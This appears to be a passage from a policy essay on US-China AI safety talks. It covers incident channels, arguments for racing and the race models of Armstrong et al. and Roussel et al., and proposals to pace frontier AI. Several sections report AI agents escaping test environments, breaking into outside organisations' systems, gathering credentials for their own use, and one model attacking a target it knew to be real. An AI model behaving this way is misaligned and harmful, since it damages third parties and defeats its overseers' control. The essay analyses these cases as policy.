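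The Chinese participants don't all take the same line, however. At the same event they described a fierce debate in China about whether AI will soon match human abilities in general, and one doubted that current methods could achieve this. That subject is fairly safe, but Xiao has also mildly criticized Beijing for having no clear public agenda for the official talks. Private conversations can be blunter. The former official in DefenseScoop's report remembers a Chinese official, who may have been joking, proposing a 75 percent safety level for weapons and asking whether failure would mean "one dead American".

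Sceptics also suspect that the Chinese participants carry official messages, or that they have no influence at home. These suspicions partly offset each other, since someone who carries messages for Beijing must have a connection to it, and hearing those messages early is useful. The worst case is a scholar who has to repeat the official position but can't affect it, and American participants may not be able to tell such a scholar from one with influence. Kyle Chan of Brookings stresses the importance of a "green light from the top" in China, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). If Chan is right, agreement among experts may have little effect until Xi supports acting on it.

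The American participants are mostly people who already think that talking to China is worthwhile. The scientists who sign statements about catastrophic AI probably also feared it before they arrived, so their consensus is weak evidence of what other scientists think. It depends heavily on who is invited. Some of Tsinghua's security scholars, for example, doubt that human-level AI is near, while the Chinese computer scientists who went to Venice signed a statement that it will probably arrive within decades.

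Edelman replies that officials don't have time for "100-hour dialogues" and need somewhere to test ideas that they can later disown. On this view, the participants' lack of authority helps, because a bad idea commits nobody. This is a good answer to the complaint that participants can't make agreements, but it doesn't help much if the Chinese side can't say what it thinks.

In one exercise in the series that met in Thailand, a weapon's software killed a pilot from the other country by mistake, and the players realized that nobody would believe it was an accident. According to the former official, this persuaded the Chinese participants to move beyond general principles and discuss how to test weapons and investigate accidents. The governments' new incident channel faces the same difficulty of convincing the other side that an accident was unintended.

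### Are the meetings becoming harder to hold?

Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet directly. Researchers worry that taking part could cause political, regulatory or reputational trouble for themselves or their employers, or make it harder to travel later. Xiao wants more meetings online or in third countries, and asks governments not to impose new sanctions just before official talks.

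The article gives no figures, and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue hasn't slowed down. It held 11 rounds in roughly its first five years and three more between February 2025 and June 2026, or about one every six months in both periods. Well-connected security scholars can apparently still meet. The problem may be worse for engineers and scientists at companies, who know the most about frontier models and have more to lose. Camp and Bachman wanted more of these people in unofficial talks. Washington accused six Chinese companies of distillation five days after the date on Xiao's article, which is unlikely to have encouraged their engineers to attend.

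## Why do advocates call talks insurance against a shared catastrophe?

The case for official talks, like Edelman's explanation of why the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has lasted, starts from dangers that both countries fear. Advocates treat talks as a kind of insurance, and their argument has four premises:

1. Some AI disasters would cross borders.
2. Neither country can prevent them alone.
3. Contact between the two countries makes these disasters less likely or less damaging.
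4. Contact costs little compared with the loss.

Someone who accepts all four should want talks even with a government they distrust, much as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

Some disasters would plausibly cross borders because the US and Chinese economies are so closely connected. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) cite two scholars who compare the global effects of a cyberattack that shut down much of Chinese manufacturing to those of the COVID pandemic. A hotline would clearly require little of the two countries, but this is less clear for joint work on testing.

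The advocates' argument depends most on the premise that contact helps. An opponent can agree that AI might cause a disaster on both sides of the Pacific and that neither government could stop it alone, yet still think that meeting Chinese officials would make no difference. The events of 2026 gave advocates some evidence that talks are useful, but much better evidence of the dangers.

### The events that revived the argument

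On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview and a program to secure critical software. The program's members included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison's (2026) *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic restricted access to give the software industry time to prepare, because it expected other models to gain similar abilities soon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNBC that Chinese developers might be only six to twelve months behind.

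For most of the previous year, the Trump administration had shown little interest in reviving the Geneva talks. Seventeen days after the Mythos announcement, a Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda in Beijing. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* suggests that Mythos was a major reason for the change, and compares it to the Chernobyl disaster, which led to international rules on reporting nuclear accidents. The timing fits that explanation, and so does Bessent's concern at the time about AI attacks on American banks. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent thought Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. Both explanations could be right, since one concerns Washington's motives and the other Beijing's.

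On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, so it had deliberately reduced their safeguards. Without being told to, the models attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. OpenAI's fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), called this a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

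OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check about 141,000 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That seems fair for most of what happened, though one older model kept attacking after recognizing that its target was real. The newest of the three models stopped when it realized this.

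None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. OpenAI's August account is more troubling. Some of its agents turned from their own tests to gathering access and credentials that might be useful to the agents as a group. Both developers had lost track of what their models were doing, in one case for months. Chinese developers can have the same problem. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, models from Google and Beijing's Moonshot AI also acted outside the intended scope of safety tests. Amodei has since called for pacing, but people can support talks without wanting anyone to slow down.

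### An attack by a non-state actor

Bessent stresses the danger of misuse most. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software and write the code to exploit it would supply most of the skill that a criminal group without skilled hackers needs to break in. A terrorist group could use a model to get through steps in making a pathogen that would otherwise require a trained biologist. A contagious pathogen would spread across borders by itself, and malicious software can too.

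Advocates argue that neither country can prevent such a catastrophe alone, because if only one keeps dangerous models away from criminals, the criminals can use the other's. Geopolitechs predicts that one-sided controls will collapse for this reason. Open-weight models make the problem worse, because their developers can't block dangerous requests or cut off suspicious users. Chinese developers have released many of the most capable open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which one of these models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

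This argument is convincing for biological attacks but less so for cyberattacks. Anthropic's program was one-sided, but it still helps both countries, because a repair to a widely used browser protects Chinese and American users. If Amodei's estimate was right, American companies had six to twelve months to repair the worst flaws before Chinese models could find them. A lead in AI therefore gives the United States some protection without talks. It gives much less against a new pathogen, because nobody can protect a whole population as quickly as a company can repair a browser.

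Talks would have to affect what Chinese developers do before they release a model, so Singer wants to begin with methods of testing for extreme risks. A Chinese company that doesn't know its model can help make a pathogen has no reason to hold it back, while a company with a good test at least has to decide whether to release it. Xiao suggests other measures, including a list of infrastructure deserving special protection and a voluntary "negative list" of unacceptable cyber activities. These might restrain governments, but a criminal group wouldn't follow them.

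Washington also has a self-interested reason to want Chinese developers to test their models. If American companies have to wait for a safety review and Chinese companies don't, the Chinese companies gain time. An American proposal for parallel testing can therefore reflect sincere concern about safety and also serve American commercial interests, which may be partly why some Chinese analysts distrust such proposals.

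### A developer loses control

In the second kind of disaster, nobody intends harm. A developer gives an AI system a goal, the system pursues it in a way the developer didn't foresee, and the developer doesn't notice or can't stop it. Because the system can act over the internet, the victims may be in another country. The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government service in June crossed a border this way.

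Advocates worry about a more capable system that could keep operating after its developer had noticed a problem. The July incidents were milder, and they make this easier to imagine but are not examples of it. OpenAI's staff began shutting down the test runs the day their monitoring raised an alarm, so the problem lasted because the right people hadn't noticed it, not because they couldn't stop it.

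The best recent evidence that contact between rivals can help comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but the company didn't discover it for about three months. OpenAI published its disclosure on July 21. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and had found all three of its incidents by the next day. The two affected organizations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. So one company's report led a fierce competitor to find its own hidden failures within three days, without a treaty or much trust.

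However, OpenAI put its report on a public website, where Chinese developers could read it too. The episode is therefore evidence for disclosure in general. Official talks would add something only when a company or government would otherwise keep quiet, or when the useful details are too sensitive to publish. This will sometimes be true. A developer that discovers a new way for models to evade monitoring may not want to publish it, but might agree to let its government warn the other government.

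Xiao sees the response to the Hugging Face incident as a sign that international cooperation is important, because an open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) helped contain the intruders. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face used open-source models but doesn't name their developers. This is an odd example of cooperation, though, since Hugging Face could run the Chinese model without asking anyone in China. It is better evidence that open weights are useful to defenders, which complicates any plan to restrict them.

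### An accident mistaken for an attack

The third route to disaster is the governments' reactions. Xiao describes how a false warning or an unintended cyber action could look deliberate to the other side, which might have little time or information to tell the difference and might retaliate. Brookings notes that retaliation can make the crisis worse, because each side may respond with more AI-enabled weapons, which can also fail.

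An incident channel might help in a hypothetical case where an AI agent escapes during testing at an American company and breaks into a Chinese electricity company's network. Nobody ordered the break-in, and nobody in America has noticed it. The timing in this example is based on OpenAI's account of July, when its agents got into Hugging Face's servers on July 11, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI realized on July 20 that its own models were responsible. The governments' reactions are invented.

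| Day | Without an incident channel | With an incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the Chinese network. Neither government knows. | The agent enters the Chinese network. Neither government knows. |
| 5 | Chinese engineers find the intrusion and trace it to American servers. Officials suspect preparations for sabotage. | Chinese engineers find the same evidence. A Chinese official sends it to a named American contact and asks for an explanation. |
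| 6 | Beijing protests. Washington denies involvement, and believes its own denial. | Washington replies that it ordered no such operation, and asks American developers to search their records. |
| 7 | Chinese leaders decide that the denial is a lie and order an attack on an American power company. | The developer finds the agent, shuts it down and sends details that Chinese engineers can check. |
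| 9 | The developer discovers what its agent did and tells Washington, which is now responding to a real attack. | The two governments argue about compensation. |

The most dangerous moment in the middle column comes on day 6, when American officials issue a denial they believe is true. To the Chinese side, it sounds exactly like a lie, and it looks even worse when the developer admits responsibility three days later.

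The example also suggests that the channel should carry questions as well as warnings. In November Bessent described it as a way for each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. But Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew its models were responsible, and in the example Beijing likewise has to ask before Washington has anything to report. In the Anthropic cases, questions would not have helped at first either, because as far as Anthropic could establish, neither the developer nor the victims knew anything had happened.

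The response times in the right-hand column are optimistic. OpenAI made the connection within about a day of an alarm from its own monitoring, but didn't make it for four days after Hugging Face's public announcement. A vague inquiry from Beijing might have had no more effect than that announcement. To get a quick answer, Beijing would need to share specific evidence, which would show the Americans something about how China detects intrusions. The evidence would then have to reach the right people, and it could certainly get stuck between two governments and several companies, since information got stuck even inside OpenAI. Some staff there had seen agents misbehaving in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance.

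The channel also couldn't prove that the intrusion was an accident. Technical details can show what the agent did and that it has stopped, but they can't easily show that nobody told it to start. The channel does offer time, and it gives leaders who would rather not retaliate a reason to wait for more information.

The United States and China have accused each other of hacking for years, and neither has responded with military force, so a single intrusion that caused no damage would probably not start a war. The danger would be much greater during a confrontation, such as one over Taiwan, when each side already expected an attack. Advocates have a stronger case when they present the channel as protection against a rare combination of events than when they suggest that any AI accident could lead to war.

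### Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel"

Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that all this requires rather little cooperation between the two governments. He expects each country to reduce the dangers of its own AI to protect its own security, whatever the other does. The most important decisions will be made within the two countries rather than between them, and binding agreements would be a bonus. Sheehan calls this approach "AI safety in parallel".

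One of the two purposes of talks in this approach is to make both sides more competent. Even the best scientists don't know how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful, so Sheehan thinks improving each country's ability to build it safely matters far more than getting both to adopt the same rules. American researchers could explain how they test whether a model can discover new pathogens or escape human control. Chinese officials could explain how they run a compulsory system for registering and testing models, which in Sheehan's view hasn't slowed innovation much. Sheehan thinks the United States can learn from how Chinese regulators set technical standards, but doesn't want it to copy Chinese controls on speech.

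Some safety techniques would also make a rival's models more capable. Sheehan's example is a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, which Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt. Nobody can measure safety or capability that precisely, and officials will often disagree about whether the safety gain outweighs the added capability. Still, the comparison is useful in easy cases. It would favor sharing a better way to monitor an agent and rule out sharing a test that includes instructions for making a pathogen. Where the technical details are too risky to share, Sheehan would have the two sides discuss only their general approach to testing.

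The other purpose is for each side to learn what the other is doing. Without information, leaders will assume their rival has abandoned safety to win, which gives them a reason to do the same. Sheehan doesn't expect Americans to believe a Chinese official who says Beijing takes a danger "very seriously", but they can ask which models the Chinese side has tested and what result would delay a release. Someone who has worked on the problem will give better answers than someone who hasn't, so good answers give the Americans more confidence that the other side understands the problem, though not that its intentions are good.

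This answers the common objection that talks are pointless without trust, but it has limits. A government may understand a danger and still accept it, and Sheehan admits that understanding doesn't guarantee action. The method also depends on who attends, because follow-up questions to a diplomat who has never tested a model will reveal very little. That was part of the American complaint about Geneva.

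Information may also be alarming. If American officials learned that a leading Chinese developer was skipping its tests, they might decide to hurry. Sheehan's reasoning implies that bad news can't make leaders who already assume the worst much more suspicious, while good news may reassure them. That answers the concern only if they do assume the worst. An American official who currently believes that Chinese developers are far behind and fairly cautious could come away from honest talks more worried.

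Sheehan's version is nevertheless the easiest to defend, because it requires so little. The United States would benefit even if Beijing kept no promises, as long as China became somewhat better at preventing accidents that would also hurt Americans, or revealed something about its methods. Sheehan would also refuse to loosen export controls in return for safety measures, and would walk away if that was all Beijing wanted, since safety work done reluctantly as a concession is unlikely to be any good. Sheehan accepts that this approach might not be enough if the technology develops badly.

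### How far the comparison with insurance holds

An insurance policy is a contract to pay after a loss, and a court can enforce it. Talks carry no such guarantee, and they may fail exactly when the two countries need them. A crisis serious enough to require the incident channel would also give each side reasons to stay silent, such as embarrassment, suspicion or a wish to see what the other does next. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

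Talks also differ from insurance because each country depends on its main rival, which might use a crisis to gain an advantage, whereas an insurer doesn't compete with its customers or benefit from their losses. And just as insured people are sometimes careless, a government with an incident channel might put less effort into preventing incidents. There is no sign of this yet, perhaps because the channel has done so little.

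Advocates have two replies. The more familiar is that the risk of failure in a crisis is a reason to start early. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis, and the German Marshall Fund wants leaders to build channels now while keeping their expectations low. Xiao hopes that emergency contact points will grow into a fuller crisis system. Officials who have met before and agreed on what their terms mean should find it easier to handle an ambiguous message. That is plausible, but leaders can still decide not to answer, however much their officials have practiced.

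Much of the benefit of talks comes before any crisis. If a Chinese developer learns a better way to contain its agents during tests, some accidents never happen, and no emergency call is needed. In this respect, talks are more like prevention than insurance. Neighbors who dislike each other may still compare how they store gasoline, because a fire in either house could spread.

This reply is strongest for misuse and loss of control, where better testing can prevent the harm, and weaker for an accident that one side mistakes for an attack. Better testing would make such accidents rarer, but after one, someone in the other capital would still have to answer questions about it, possibly within hours, and be believed.

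## Would talks distract the United States from winning the AI race?

The case for talks as insurance depends on their having little downside. People who see AI as a race that the United States must win doubt this. If the first country to build far more advanced AI could dominate the other, anything that slows American developers, or helps people who want to slow them, could do the United States great harm.

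### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave this argument its best-known form in June 2024, in the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that a country with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could run billions of automated scientists and engineers and might make a century's military progress in less than a decade. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost only 292 people. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough. He thinks this could hold even against a country with nuclear weapons, because better sensors and swarms of tiny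 drones could find and disable those weapons.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to lead partly for safety. Nobody yet knows how to control a system much smarter than its makers, and he thinks developers may have to pause for six months or so at a critical moment to work on the problem. A country could do that and stay ahead if its lead were two years, but not if it were two months. He considers a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could secretly resume work and become unbeatable. Once the United States had clearly won, though, he would offer China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for safety rules. McGuire similarly plans to press Beijing first and bargain later. Lawfare reported that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis, so he stood to gain if investors believed it.

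The Trump administration framed AI as a race in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan's opening lines, quoted by Asia Times, compare AI to the space race and predict that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. This is a milder claim than Aschenbrenner's, because on this view the country in second place would lose some influence and income but not its independence. *America's AI Action Plan* also calls for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

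Bessent has since gone further than the plan. At an event held by the news site Breitbart on September 8, 2026, he said that if China pulled away from the United States on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). He also rejected a pause that day, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Yet twelve days later, Bessent proposed an incident channel to He Lifeng in New York. The official who makes the race argument most bluntly evidently thinks it rules out a pause but not talks.

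### Can anyone win?

In *Panda vs. Eagle*, Brakel (2024) replies to Aschenbrenner that racing makes sense only if somebody can win. Brakel is policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that developers can build it safely. He points out that Aschenbrenner himself calls control unsolved and says failure could be catastrophic. A country that builds a system it can't control gains nothing by building it first, and its citizens suffer along with everyone else.

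This is a good reply to Bessent, whose top priority is staying ahead. It is less effective against Aschenbrenner, who wants the lead to give developers time to solve the problem. The two men really disagree about whether developers could learn to control superintelligence in the time a lead would provide, and whether the leading country would use the time that way. Nobody knows the answer to either question, but the current lead is discouraging by Aschenbrenner's own standard. Curtis reports in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* that Bessent put the American lead at three to six months in April 2026. That is much closer to the two months Aschenbrenner considers hopeless than to the two years he wants.

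Brakel also argues that if Beijing believed Washington was about to gain a decisive military advantage, it might attack first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that the fear alone could make governments quick to shoot in a crisis. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side could misjudge how far ahead the other was. Aschenbrenner agrees that the incentive to strike first would be "tremendous".

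Both arguments assume that superintelligence would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues also mention the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, a country could survive being second, so it would have much less reason to race or to attack whoever is ahead. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the same assumptions that make winning so valuable also make the race extremely dangerous. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive advantage and that governments put survival first.

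### What talks could cost

These arguments are about slowing down, and a meeting about incident warnings doesn't slow anybody down. To object to talks, a supporter of racing has to explain how they would shrink the American lead. Talks could take up officials' attention, strengthen support for regulation at home, or lead to limits on development.

The talks seem to distract little from the race. American companies build the models, not the Treasury, and in New York AI took up only part of one eight-hour meeting. The distillation accusations and the new chip restrictions show that the administration also kept competing while it talked. More technical talks would be a bigger distraction, because the few people in government who can test a frontier model have other work to do. R Street worries, by contrast, that the talks may get too little expert attention. It thinks a finance ministry is suited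 to tariffs and currencies and should not set technical norms for AI.

A more reasonable worry is that talks would lead to more regulation at home. A government that considers AI dangerous enough to discuss with its main rival may find it harder to argue that American companies need no new rules. So far, though, lawmakers who want rules have had more striking evidence to cite than the talks. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), issued by the sponsors of three such laws, cites AI agents that hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, cited the escaped OpenAI and Anthropic models when he called for mandatory rules in an August statement from his office. Senator Bernie Sanders also cited models that had gone rogue when he demanded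 an immediate pause. Trump was still promising to block strong regulation on the day he discussed guardrails with Xi.

On the available record, fear of China has delayed American AI companies more than talks with China have. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes this at least partly to officials' suspicion that Chinese entities could get hold of American models and use them to attack American infrastructure. The Center for American Progress adds that Chinese open-weight models were exempt from the review that American models went through.

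The possibility that talks will lead to limits deserves more attention because some advocates openly want that. Bessent also expects the agenda to expand. He said in November that the need to manage new areas of risk will grow as the technology advances, according to ChinaTechNews.com.

### Do R Street's treaties fit?

R Street supports talks but fears this drift, and offers two historical warnings. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships by tonnage. Japan withdrew in 1934, after the others had spent years planning their navies around those limits. They could at least see what Japan was doing. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in which governments promised to give up biological weapons, but secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history. R Street thinks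 an AI treaty would carry both risks, because cheating would be so hard to detect.

These are fair warnings about treaties whose limits nobody can verify, but they are poor evidence that talks drift into such treaties, because both treaties came from negotiations meant to limit weapons. Governments went to Washington in 1921 to discuss cutting their navies, and on the first day the American secretary of state proposed scrapping ships. Diplomats negotiated the biological weapons treaty at a standing disarmament conference. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the treaty isn't what first put it at a disadvantage to the Soviet Union.

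The Cold War hotline, R Street's example of harmless contact, probably did not lead Washington and Moscow to limit nuclear tests. They signed the test treaty less than seven weeks after agreeing to the hotline in 1963, which looks a little like drift, but they had been negotiating about tests since 1958. The fright of the Cuban missile crisis the year before more likely led to both agreements. An AI catastrophe that the United States and China narrowly avoided could likewise lead them to agree to limits, whether or not they already had a channel.

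Aschenbrenner, who also cites the naval treaty, offers a more useful test of whether an agreement is safe, which is how much a cheater could gain. The American and Soviet arms cuts of the 1980s left each side with thousands of nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would have changed little. Cheating on an AI limit could matter more if a few months of secret work were decisive. An incident channel passes this test because a government that hides an accident leaves the other side less informed, but no less able to build whatever it wants. An agreement to slow development fails unless each side can detect cheating early.

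### A model of the race

The idea that one side has to run because the other is running also has a mathematical form. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams, which could be countries, competing to build the first very powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum.
- Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
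- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions take time. The highest score wins.
- The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. A winner at 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the enmity between the teams. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

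Suppose the United States has a capability of 1.5 and China 1.0, out of a maximum of 2, and the enmity between them is 1.

If both countries know both numbers, America knows it is ahead by 0.5. If America kept its safety level above 0.5, China could overtake it by abandoning nearly all precautions, and would do so because an American success is worth nothing to China. America therefore cuts its safety level to 0.5 and wins, with a 50% chance of disaster.

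If each country knows only its own capability, each sets its safety level at half that number under the paper's formula. America chooses 0.75 and wins with a 25% chance of disaster. If neither country knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety, because a small cut in precautions would add too little to the chance of winning to justify the risk.

These are the results for one pair of capabilities. The formulas also give the average chance of disaster over all possible pairs:

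| Enmity | Maximum capability | Neither knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A lower maximum means that skill matters less and cutting corners matters more, which is why the last row looks so bad.

When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In the example, that is 0.5 divided by 1. America could reach complete safety by doubling its lead, as Aschenbrenner would like, or by halving its enmity with China, as advocates of talks would like. But nobody can measure enmity between countries, and it is unclear how much talks reduce it. The presidents met three times in 2026, but the accusations and chip restrictions continued.

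The model raises a problem for one of Sheehan's arguments for talks, that each side will behave better if it can see what the other is doing. In the first two rows of the table, the best-informed countries are also in the most danger. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found more mixed effects. Countries compete less when they learn they are far apart, but have more reason to cut corners when they learn they are close. The same is true in the example. If China's capability were 0.4, America would be ahead by more than 1 and, knowing this, could be completely safe.

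However, the dangerous knowledge in the model is about capability, and the two countries already know a lot about each other's capabilities. Companies publish their test scores, and American engineers can download many of the best Chinese AI models. Sheehan mainly wants the two sides to share what they know about safety. The model leaves this out, since its teams already know exactly how much risk each level of precaution carries. Real developers don't, as OpenAI and Anthropic discovered in July. A better way to contain an AI agent could reduce the risk without slowing developers down.

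Keeping the two kinds of information apart would take care. If American officials told Chinese officials that an AI system had passed a test of its ability to design pathogens, they would disclose both a danger and a capability. The model is a reason to share testing methods more freely than results. In the last row of the table, however, openness is safer than private knowledge, so this advice depends on how hostile the two countries are and how much they can gain by taking risks.

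Armstrong and colleagues didn't intend their model as a forecast. The teams in it choose once and can't make agreements, although the paper recommends trust-building and agreements as ways to escape the race. The model also assumes that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory, which is hard to believe of the disasters that worry Brakel, in which everyone dies.

### The proposals to pace the frontier

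On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Willison, its 1,324 signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing "automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They worry that such automation could speed up progress until people no longer understand or control the results, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

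The signatories accept Bessent's premise. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they acknowledge no company can risk slowing down alone. Bessent concludes that a pause is therefore impossible, but the signatories think somebody should work out how to slow everyone down together.

Their employers agreed, at least publicly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape the letter's language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Anthropic said the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate pacing as soon as possible. The Center for American Progress reports that both companies had paused training on new models after the July incidents but largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. A company gives up nothing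 by supporting a mechanism that doesn't exist, and a slowdown that applied to everyone could suit the companies already ahead. Still, companies that profit from moving fast don't usually ask their government to help slow things down.

The Center for American Progress wanted Washington to raise pacing at the September talks, and suggested five results to aim for. The governments have achieved part of one or two:

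| Proposal | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | An agreed incident channel, with no official word that it is working |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down | None published |
| A regular working group on pacing | A general AI dialogue, with no public sign that it covers pacing |
| A joint declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public | None announced |
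| A statement by both presidents on loss of control and further talks on pacing | Separate summaries of their meetings, with no commitment on pacing |

The definition is the most important of these for anyone who fears drift. If the two sides agreed in advance on a narrow set of dangers that would justify slowing down, neither could easily use the agreement to hold back ordinary competition. The think tank wants to start with a narrow definition but says it could expand over time, which is what R Street fears.

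An advantage of the proposal on research is that it doesn't require Beijing's cooperation. Even if Chinese developers published nothing in return, they might use American work on controlling AI to make their own models safer. The think tank limits the proposal to alignment and control research because it shares the concern that China could appropriate other American technology.

Talks have not slowed AI development in either country. The dialogue that Bessent described in November includes no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

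### Has anyone tested whether China would pause?

Bessent's remark is a strong objection to the United States pausing while China does not. It is untested as a prediction of how China would respond to an offer for both countries to slow down, and neither government has said publicly that Washington made one. According to a Reuters report cited by the Center for American Progress, American officials had floated a much smaller idea before the New York meeting, that AI companies in both countries should "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks.

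The indirect evidence of Chinese restraint is mixed. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, which suggests little restraint. Agreeing to slow down would also mean accepting second place, at least for a while. But Rendall and colleagues judge that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and MacCarthy wrote in July that Beijing was moving toward restricting its most capable models to approved users. That would slow the spread of dangerous models, though not necessarily their development. Shortly before the September talks, Chinese state television suggested joint testing and possible regulation of capabilities that could cause serious harm, but demanded that Washington first show that any rules would bind American companies.

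Whether an offer could succeed depends on how each government weighs disaster against defeat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, extend the older race model so that losing control can be worse than losing to a rival. Each of two countries either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with none. For two equally capable countries, a winner who takes everything and moderate uncertainty about the technology, their formulas divide the possibilities roughly like this:

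- If a government thinks a catastrophe would be less than 0.8 times as bad as victory would be good, it races whatever its rival does.
- Between 0.8 and 2.2 times, it pauses if its rival pauses and races if its rival races.
- Above 2.2 times, it pauses whatever its rival does.

The exact numbers mean little, since the 15% is a guess based on surveys of experts. Some of the researchers also work for the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral about a moratorium. But talks could matter most in the middle range. Bessent would be right there that America shouldn't pause while China races, but both countries would be better off if both paused, and each would pause if it were confident that the other would too. Outside that range, promises from China wouldn't change what America should do.

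In the model, a lead makes the country in front more willing to pause, because it has less to gain by taking risks, and makes the country behind less willing. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a comfortable lead leaves room for caution. It gives less support to his plan to offer China a deal from that position, since China might see American caution as a chance to catch up.

The Center for American Progress proposes that American officials brief the Chinese side on the Hugging Face incident, take questions, and then ask directly whether China is open to developing ways to pace AI. Asking carries some risk for Washington, because Beijing could say yes without meaning it, and the administration would then face pressure at home to slow down before anyone could check what Chinese developers were doing. A yes would therefore mean little without a way to verify it. A clear refusal, however,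 would be evidence for Bessent's claim, which now lacks it.

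## How did DeepSeek's releases change the American argument?

The case for racing depends on the United States having a lead worth protecting. In January 2025 many Americans began to doubt that it had one. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, had built a model that matched OpenAI's best on some mathematics tests. The company let anyone download the model, and had reported spending only about $6 million on the main part of the training. Advocates and opponents of engagement could both cite this in support of what they already believed.

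### What DeepSeek released and what it cost

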